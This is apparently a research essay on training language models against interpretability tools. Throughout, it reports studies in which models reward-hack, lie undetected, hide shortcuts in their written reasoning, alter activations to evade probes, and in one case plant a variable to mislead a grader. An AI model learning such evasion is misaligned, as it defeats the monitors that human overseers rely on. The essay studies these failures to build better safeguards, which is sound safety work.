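With GRPO, the share of the trained model's replies that were deceptive jumped to more than 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the detector got worse, and it stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. This is probably because GRPO lets a model try many replies and learn which ones score well, while DPO gives it only two replies per question. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so the 8% in the first row could be mostly judging error.

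The amount of deception also depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's text close to that of an honest starting model. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the detector caught around 90% of lies.

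All the reported detector scores come from the original model's activations. The models in this study therefore evaded the detector through what they wrote, and the scores can't be used to tell whether their activations changed too. The detector remained somewhat useful, because many of the lies from the model in the second row scored well above truthful replies. These lies fell below the threshold used in training, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

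Taufeeque and colleagues found similar conditions in a programming task where a model can cheat by hardcoding the expected test results into its program. Across four models, strengthening either the KL penalty or the probe penalty made honest solutions more likely. When both were strong enough, the models passed the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. With weaker penalties, some models kept cheating but wrote text that the probe scored as honest, often with a lower deception score than honest solutions received.

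A high detection rate isn't always necessary. In *Steering RL Training*, a study of cheating on programming problems, a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run. The probe did better than a monitor that used the true labels with enough errors added to lower its accuracy to 90%. A minority of runs still showed signs of evasion.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for harmful text that a probe failed to flag, so no honest reply could earn a high reward. The models learned to evade some probes. About 30% of the evasion remained when the researchers ran identical text through the original and trained models, so that share came from changed activations rather than wording. Indirect pressure can therefore change activations in a way that misleads a probe, at least when the reward calls for the behaviour that the probe detects.

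In Gupta and Jenner's study, probes that judge each token separately were vulnerable, while probes that use attention or take the highest score across a text held up. A LatentQA decoder also uses attention to combine many tokens, which might help it. But the study's models learned by trial and error, without gradients passing through the probes. A probe that holds up under that training may still fail when training uses gradients to calculate how to change the probe's input.

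### Probes can fail without any penalty

A probe can also stop working when it plays no part in the model's training. Taufeeque and colleagues ran reinforcement learning, without a probe penalty, on programming problems where the model could see the test and shorter answers scored better, which made hardcoding the best strategy. Before training, general-purpose deception probes detected hardcoding with a score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Afterwards they scored between 0.38 and 0.66, and retraining them on the same general examples of deception did not help.

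A new probe trained on examples from the task itself scored 1.00, so the information was still in the activations. The researchers think the models had come to represent hardcoding as honest. The share of responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%, which fits that explanation. If it is right, the deception probes were accurate in a sense, since the models no longer represented their cheating as deceptive, but they were useless for catching it.

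Adding a probe penalty did not make the drift larger. This is reassuring about indirect pressure, but it complicates any test of a decoder after steering. If the decoder loses accuracy, the cause could be the gradient through the decoder or simply the change in the model. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model to behave the same way without using the decoder.

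The new probe worked because the researchers could label its training examples by looking at the programs. But nobody can label a model's goals this way, and goals are what a developer would most want a decoder to read.

### Scoring text with a frozen copy

The interpretability company Goodfire kept a model's changing activations out of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims. One set of probes flags claims that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short intervention. Two other probes score these interventions, and the reward comes from those scores.

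The labels for the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly as the judge for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. When each method chose among 256 candidate interventions, the probes' success rate was also nearly 15 percentage points higher than that of Gemma grading the candidates in words.

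In the main result, the trained model produces 58% fewer hallucinations, but only with the probes running beside it and choosing the best of 32 interventions each time. Its own first drafts contain 10% fewer hallucinations. Inserting the interventions into the text, which affects what the model writes next, adds 35 points to the reduction, and the claims they fix or retract add 13. The same monitoring and inserted interventions reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original model, before this training.

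The improvement in the first drafts doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each intervention, not those of the model being trained. If h⁰(y) stands for the copy's activations on text y, the reward is R(y, h⁰(y)). Training does not change h⁰(y) for a given text, so the activation term of the gradient is zero and only the text term remains.

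In its summary of *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire credits the frozen copy with preventing gradients from flowing through the probes. A policy-gradient method would not have sent gradients through them anyway. The copy does protect against the side effect that Gupta and Jenner observed. If training happens to change the model's activations in a way that would mislead a probe, the change earns no reward.

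Running the probe on a copy of the original model can't prevent the trained model from evading it through the text it writes. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read only the original model's activations, and GRPO still produced undetected lies. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying the probe's score by scores for whether the intervention was readable and whether it was on topic. Their task was also easier to do honestly, because a model that isn't sure of a claim can retract it and earn a reward, while Cundy and Gleave's labellers usually preferred a lie that went undetected.

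The probes stayed useful after 360 training steps. The reward probes selected equally successful interventions whether they ran on the trained model's activations or the original's, though this comparison used a single training run. The probes that detect false claims also worked on the trained model's activations. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% of all hallucinations. The paper doesn't give the same figures for the original model, so it's unclear whether the probes had lost any accuracy.

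Goodfire takes this as encouraging evidence that training on a tool need not ruin it, but calls it "only a first data point". It is stronger evidence about drift than about resistance to pressure, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing the activations. Prasad and colleagues also accept that more training might lead the model to evade the probes.

The frozen copy can't be used for frozen-decoder steering. Steering uses a fixed request x, so the copy's activations h⁰(x) would be the same at every step. The decoder's answer would never change, so the loss would be constant and its gradient would be zero. A developer could instead have the target model write replies and apply the decoder to the copy's activations on those replies. But that would be reinforcement learning with the decoder used to score text, and it would lose the direct gradient that distinguishes the method.

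The copy could still be useful as a check after steering. A developer could run the steered model's replies through the original model and ask the decoder about the resulting activations. Neither the original model nor the decoder has changed, so any difference from the usual reading must come from what the steered model wrote. If the decoder answered "Promote veganism" only when it read the steered model's own activations, the replies would not support that answer.

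### Gradients through a frozen probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested direct and indirect pressure on the same small model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. Wehner and Fritz asked the model to respond to toxic comments from the internet. Each probe was a linear classifier trained on the activations from 500 replies to predict whether a text classifier would label a reply toxic.

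For indirect pressure, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe scored their toxicity. DPO then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one, with no gradient through the probe. In a comparison run, the text classifier scored the replies instead.

For direct pressure, they fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added a penalty:

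total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p

Here p is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigns to the model's activations, and λ was 1 in the main experiment. The gradient of p passes back through the probe to the model's weights. This is the closest published experiment to frozen-decoder steering, because both use fixed text and pass the gradient through a frozen tool.

The table shows how well the probes distinguished toxic replies from others after training. Held-out probes were not used in training, and retrained probes were fitted to the new model's activations. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

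| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, gradient through one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, gradient through ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

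DPO with probes reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the probes could still detect it afterwards. Surprisingly, the probes did worse when the text classifier chose the replies. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. This explanation seems unlikely, because DPO trains the model only on pairs of texts in either case, and the probe's scores never enter the loss. The difference may also be noise. Each method had one training run, and if the researchers scored the probes on the same 100 replies they used to measure toxicity, the text-classifier run had only 11 toxic replies. The standard error of that run's 0.866 result would then be about 0.07.

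In the fine-tuning runs, backpropagating a penalty through one probe lowered that probe's score from 0.974 to 0.942, and a retrained probe scored 0.973. The penalty therefore did little harm to the probes, but it also had little effect on behaviour. Toxicity was 35% with the penalty and 38% without it, a difference well within the noise for 100 prompts.

The penalty was also weak. It could add at most 1 to the loss, because p is a probability, while the language-modelling loss was about 3.5. The two terms also conflicted, because the language-modelling loss trained the model to predict toxic comments while the penalty discouraged activations that looked toxic.

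In a preliminary experiment, Wehner and Fritz raised λ as high as 1,000. The penalty should then have dominated training, yet 34% to 39% of replies were still toxic, compared with 40% without a penalty. They don't report the probes' accuracy after these runs, which would have been the most useful figure for judging frozen-decoder steering. If the probes had stopped detecting toxicity while the model remained toxic, that would have been obfuscation under direct pressure. But the penalty may have had little effect on either the probes' accuracy or the model's toxicity.

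The scores in the table measure only whether a probe ranks toxic replies above others, so they would stay the same if training lowered all of the probe's outputs equally. A monitor that kept its old threshold would then miss toxic replies that it used to catch. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened, and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

However, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that models can learn activations that get past the monitors reading them.

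### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

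Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in these words.

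If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Most shortcuts still left some trace in the reasoning, so the monitor would have become less reliable but not useless.

This can happen without any gradient passing through the monitor. Written reasoning is part of the text y, so the text term acts directly on the words the monitor reads. It can make an incriminating sentence less probable while leaving the shortcut in the answer. With a probe penalty in reinforcement learning, the text term changes the activations the probe reads only indirectly, by changing what the model writes.

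In this respect, frozen-decoder steering is closer to Google's accident than to the experiments with probes as rewards. Training changes the same activations that the decoder reads, just as the penalty changed the reasoning that a monitor would read. The important difference is that Google's model evidently benefited from shortcuts, so there was a reason for them to continue after the model stopped mentioning them.

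### Accuracy of a LatentQA decoder after steering

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of a LatentQA decoder's accuracy on a model steered with that decoder. The toxicity experiment comes closest, but it used a linear probe, and its penalty competed with another objective.

The best reason to expect less trouble from LIT is that it has no competing objective. In every experiment above where obfuscation was common, the unwanted behaviour earned a reward, so the models that scored highest kept the behaviour and avoided detection. Pan and colleagues' method doesn't reward the target model for its old behaviour. If steering changes only what the decoder reads, it does so because that change was easy for training to find. LIT would lose this advantage if a developer combined steering with training that rewards the unwanted behaviour, for example by steering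 a sales assistant towards honesty while also rewarding it for sales.

A KL penalty is one of the most effective protections in reinforcement learning, but it could make matters worse in steering. In the earlier two-number example, the activations (2.5, 0) and (0, 1.25) met the decoder's target equally well. Moving to (2.5, 0) changes the model's behaviour and incurs a KL penalty, while moving to (0, 1.25) does neither. On the requests used for steering, a KL penalty would therefore favour the solution that makes the decoder's output misleading.

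Retraining may also be less reliable for decoders than for probes. The decoders that Bersia and Gaintseva retrained apparently learned to leave out a secret word that was always present. A trait that steering added to every activation would likewise be present throughout the retraining data.

A damaged decoder might give the chosen answer to the steered question whatever the model is doing, yet still answer other questions correctly. Its probabilities on the steered question might also retain some information. If it always answers "honest", but with probability 0.99 for honest replies and 0.90 for lies, a developer could still tell the two apart by setting a new threshold, much as Wehner and Fritz suggest for probes.

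A fairly small experiment could measure this. Researchers would instruct a model to deceive the user in half of a set of conversations, both before and after steering it towards honesty. They would check the replies to confirm that the model had followed the instruction, since a model that refused to lie would leave no deception to detect. For each version of the model, they would then compare the probabilities that the decoder gives to "honest" in the two halves. Repeating the test on a copy fine-tuned on honest replies without the decoder would show how much of any decline in the decoder's ability to detect deception comes from ordinary drift.

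## Should developers train on interpretability tools, and under what conditions?

The argument over training on interpretability tools began before most of the experiments. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, warned in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes them harder to detect.

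In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process behind it or on any technique for analysing that process. He argued that developers need such techniques to find out when the model is misbehaving, and he called breaking the rule "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, quotes both warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and thinks they are entirely right about the obvious ways of training language models.

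In his version of the argument, Yudkowsky accepts that some of the training does what the developer wants. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of it does, and how useful the tool was before anyone trained on it.

### What auditors could lose

Anthropic used NLAs to look for hidden problems in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never mentioned a grader in what it wrote.

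Readings can also make a model look less suspicious. When researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the answer. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features also showed that it computed the answer in advance.

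In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with NLAs found the root cause more often than agents without them, and could find it without seeing the training data responsible.

Suppose a developer audits its models with such a tool, and each training run has a 50% chance of producing an honest model that passes, a 40% chance of producing a dishonest model that fails, and a 10% chance of producing a dishonest model that passes. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains another, the model that finally passes is dishonest with probability 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%, compared with 50% without the audit.

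Suppose instead that the developer trains on the tool until every model passes. The 10% that would have passed anyway are still dishonest, and so are any of the 40% that only learned to hide their dishonesty. To do better than the audit, the training must make more than five in six of that 40% honest. With a weaker tool that catches only 10% of models and misses 40%, the training would need to make just over half of the 10% it catches honest. Training on a good auditing tool is therefore harder to justify than training on a poor one.

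The calculation assumes that the developer starts again after a failed audit. A developer who instead keeps adjusting the training until the model passes is also optimising against the audit, though more slowly.

### The case for research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes the worry about audits seriously but doesn't think it justifies a taboo on research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. By convention, developers train on behaviour, think it bad to train on written reasoning, and don't bother with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently from behaviour. Some goals may be easier to specify through internals, such as having a model do the right thing for the right reason, and not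 only because someone is watching.

As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have published rules about training against probes or decoders, so this convention is the closest thing to a policy. Google did say, however, that it had penalized a model's written reasoning by accident.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that if training on behaviour teaches a model to hide something, the developer can still check the written reasoning and then the activations. But if training on activations makes the bad behaviour disappear, the commenter argued, the activations may just have become harder to read, and there is nothing further upstream to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, which don't all fail together. Activation oracles might still work when probes fail, and a probe for one concept might still work when a probe for another doesn't.

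The same commenter worried that developers will probably use a technique that seems to stop cheating unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda thinks that outside researchers could easily test for this, and that adding internals to a frontier company's training system would be too much trouble without large gains. Another commenter estimated that the engineering would take a few days, in which case the technical difficulty would do little to deter developers.

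Nanda also doubts that auditors have much to lose yet. In February 2026 he trusted no existing lie detector and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published assessments experimental. Anthropic's NLA paper, published three months later, makes the potential loss more concrete, but it still recommends using other methods to check what an NLA suggests.

Nanda worries about training a model directly against a probe, and also about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which could make the model's representations hard to read with any probe. If the probe is frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward.

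A commenter guessed the opposite about direct pressure, that a gradient through one probe would most likely defeat only that probe, whereas reinforcement learning might teach a model to evade many. If the same is true of decoders, a second decoder should still work after steering with a frozen decoder. Nanda lists the survival of activation oracles as an open question.

### Keeping the reward away from the reading

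Byrnes defends a form of training on internals that he thinks the human brain already uses. People can feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to beliefs, much as a probe's score responds to activations. Byrnes argues that rewards change what people want, while beliefs mostly change through prediction, so the reward doesn't directly alter the beliefs that trigger it.

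This protection is incomplete. In a note later added to the post, Byrnes says that if a system happens to try a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward will make that plan more common. He also stresses that language models don't have separate stores of beliefs and desires. His argument doesn't support frozen-decoder steering, because the gradient in that method changes the activations that the decoder reads.

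Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use a monitor to detect cheating but don't penalise the model for it. Instead, they confine the resulting update to a set of extra weights, which they remove after training. A cheat that the monitor misses earns no more reward than one it detects, so the model has less reason to learn to evade the monitor. Removing the extra weights also prevented some cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. So far the method has worked on small models with simple monitors.

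### Goodfire's plan and its critics

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to use interpretability to work out what each training example would teach a model and then choose which of those things it learns. In its illustration, a model trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Splitting the gradient into labelled features shows that the model would get better at mathematics and also start talking like a pirate. A developer could then keep the improvement in mathematics and reject the pirate speech.

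Simply removing the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model finds another way to learn the same thing from the data. Goodfire says it has other methods that training has not yet circumvented, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop". Critics object that nobody can label every part of a gradient, so unwanted lessons could survive in the parts the developer doesn't understand, and training would favour them there.

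Goodfire also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Developers would train with tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keep for the final test activation oracles and LatentQA decoders, which are slower but can detect more complicated patterns. Frozen-decoder steering instead trains on the kind of tool that Goodfire would save for testing.

It may be hard to keep the tools used for training separate from those used for monitoring. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* presented probes as monitors for detecting cheating. Seven weeks later, the company announced that it had trained models with a penalty based on a cheating probe. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) that the models had a file of answers to mathematics puzzles and instructions not to open it. Models given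 ordinary training opened it almost every time, while those trained with the penalty almost never did. When the models moved on to chess problems, the one trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the one trained with it.

The results are striking, though the models were about 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Booth also reports that the penalty can shift the pattern for cheating so that the probe no longer detects it. According to the paper's co-author Thomas Fel, recalibrating the probe could make the pattern detectable again, and more sophisticated tools could find it if recalibration failed. Those tools are useful as a backup only if developers don't train on them too.

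In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but considers their access narrower than OpenAI had promised. An assessor who analyses a model's internals needs to know which interpretability tools the developer has trained on, because a clean result from one of those tools is weak evidence.

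### Is a held-out measure really held out?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a different limit from Mowshowitz's. He thinks developers must keep some test out of training so that they can find out what a model is really thinking, and adds that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". This would permit training on a decoder as long as the developer kept a sufficiently different test out of training.

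In *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Aether tested whether monitors left out of training keep working when a model is trained against another monitor. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems that it could pass by hardcoding the answer. They penalised the model according to one monitor's suspicion score and tracked several other monitors. Some monitors were language models that read the output, with or without the written reasoning, and the rest were probes.

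They distinguish evasion, where the model's cheating starts to look less suspicious to the monitor, from degradation, where the monitor's scores for cheating and honest work move closer together. Changing the monitor's threshold can fix evasion but not degradation.

Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. Training against weak language-model monitors seemed to degrade the probes, while training against strong ones made most of the other monitors better at detecting cheating. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted even the direction of the effects between probes and language-model monitors.

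For example, in one run the model learned to fool a weak monitor by claiming hundreds of times that its code was perfect, whether or not it was cheating. A strong monitor that read the reasoning and output began rating everything as suspicious, and its score for telling cheating from honest work fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and both probes ended up no better than chance.

The study covers one model and one type of task, and many of its error bars are wide. Its probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so only a change in the text could make them fail. Frozen-decoder steering changes activations directly, which could also make a second decoder fail. The researchers plan to test NLAs and other tools that developers use in audits.

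### Four conditions, applied to steering

The experiments and arguments so far suggest four conditions for training on an interpretability tool:

1. The developer keeps at least one useful measure out of training and has evidence that the training won't damage it.
2. No gradient passes through the tool into the activations it reads.
3. Training can easily find the desired behaviour, and nothing rewards the unwanted behaviour when the tool misses it.
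4. The developer checks, during training and afterwards, that the tools still tell good behaviour from bad.

Frozen-decoder steering breaks the rule about gradients by design. It partly meets the condition on rewards, since LIT doesn't reward the target's old behaviour, but it doesn't reward the new behaviour either. Pan and colleagues' published recipe includes neither held-out measures nor repeated checks, so a developer who wanted them would have to add them. Repeated checks carry a risk, because a developer who keeps changing the training in response to a held-out measure is gradually training on it.

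Breaking the rule about gradients matters less for some uses than others. Nanda speculates that training on internals to improve a skill or style would harm audits much less than training on them for safety. By that reasoning, steering a model towards vegan recipes would do little harm, because few auditors need a decoder to find out whether a model promotes veganism. Steering towards honesty would do the most harm, because the training acts on whatever the decoder reads to detect lies.

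A developer can reduce this drawback by auditing the model before steering it, while the decoder's answers are still independent evidence. The developer can repeat this audit later by removing the LoRA. Such an audit can reveal problems from earlier training but not those introduced by steering. Steering should also be the last stage of training, since later training that rewards results could exploit a gap between what the decoder reads and what the model does.

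For now, the method seems reasonable for research and for traits that a developer can verify from the model's replies. It isn't a sound way to make a deployed model honest, because nobody has measured how it affects the tools that would detect a failure.

### A test plan

A research group could measure this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in Pan and colleagues' main experiments. With decoders in place of Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes, the plan would be:

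1. Train a steering decoder on Pan and colleagues' data from layer 15. Train a held-out decoder on different data, such as questions about the target's own text, from layer 24.
2. Record how well each decoder separates lies from honest replies in the original model, using conversations where the researchers can check the facts.
3. Steer the target towards honesty with the steering decoder only.
4. Count the steered model's false statements on new kinds of prompts where lying would pay.
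5. Repeat the test of both decoders on the steered model, and train a fresh decoder on its activations.
6. Fine-tune another copy of the original model on honest replies, without a decoder. Stop when it makes false statements as often as the steered model does, and run the same tests on it.

Layer 24 is a useful place for the held-out decoder because the steering LoRA stops at layer 15. The activations there have passed through nine layers whose weights haven't changed, so they should be closer to what the model is about to write.

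The researchers would need a fair number of conversations. With 100 lies and 100 honest replies, a detection score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop of less than about 0.09 between two models could be noise. They should also repeat the steering with several random seeds, since training runs can differ a lot.

The table gives the most likely meaning of each result. "Works" means a decoder separates lies from honest replies about as well as a decoder did on the original model.

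| False statements on new prompts | Held-out decoder | Fresh decoder | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Works | Works | Steering changed the behaviour and left other decoders usable |
| Fewer | Fails | Works | Steering changed the behaviour, but old decoders need replacing |
| As before | Works | Works | Steering changed mainly what the steering decoder reads |
| As before | Fails | Works | Obfuscation that a new decoder can see through |
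| As before | Fails | Fails | Obfuscation that may defeat decoders in general |

If false statements become rarer and both decoders fail, the model may tell too few lies to test the decoders on. The researchers would then have to instruct it to lie.

If the held-out decoder does as badly on the fine-tuned copy as on the steered model, ordinary drift is probably the cause. If it fails only on the steered model, the gradient through the steering decoder is the more likely cause. When steering doesn't change the behaviour, there is no improvement for a fine-tuned copy to match, so the original model is the right comparison.

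If the fresh decoder fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a decoder trained only on the steered model might learn to leave out honesty, as Bersia and Gaintseva's retrained decoders left out a secret. The researchers could avoid this by switching the LoRA off for half of the training examples, so that the trait varies. They could also train a probe on labelled lies to check whether the activations still contain the information.

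### Blind spots that two decoders share

The held-out decoder may pass every test on ordinary text and still make the same mistake as the steering decoder after steering. Suppose h₁ and h₂ from the earlier example are always equal in activations from ordinary text. A held-out decoder with log-odds of 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ and another with log-odds of 2.5h₁ would then give identical answers on ordinary text, so no test on that text could tell them apart.

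At (0, 1.25), the steering decoder gives the chosen answer a probability of 92%, but the probability of the behaviour is still 50%. The held-out decoder that relies mostly on h₂ also gives 92%, which would seem to confirm the false reading. The error would be visible from the held-out decoder that uses only h₁, which gives 50%.

Two decoders copied from one model start with the same weights, so they are more likely to rely on the same numbers in an activation. Similar training data would make this even more likely. An NLA also starts as a copy of the target model, so it may be less independent of a LIT decoder than its different training suggests.

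Before steering anything, researchers could test whether the steering decoder and the held-out decoder share blind spots. They would take activations from a model that is about to lie, use the steering decoder's gradient to adjust them until that decoder outputs "honest", and let the model continue from the adjusted activations. If the model still lies and the held-out decoder also outputs "honest", the decoders share a blind spot and the developer needs a different check. The test doesn't change the model's weights, and a few hundred examples would show how common shared blind spots are.

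A decoder built from another model family, such as the Qwen decoder that reads Llama's activations through an adapter, would at least start from different weights. Anthropic has developed a check that needs no separate decoder. Its researchers fine-tuned models to have known behaviours, such as acting like a mechanic who plays down safety problems, and then trained one LoRA that makes any of these models describe its behaviour when asked. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviours. It could reveal a goal in a steered model that the steering decoder misses, but it relies on the model's description of itself, and nobody has tested whether steering distorts that too.
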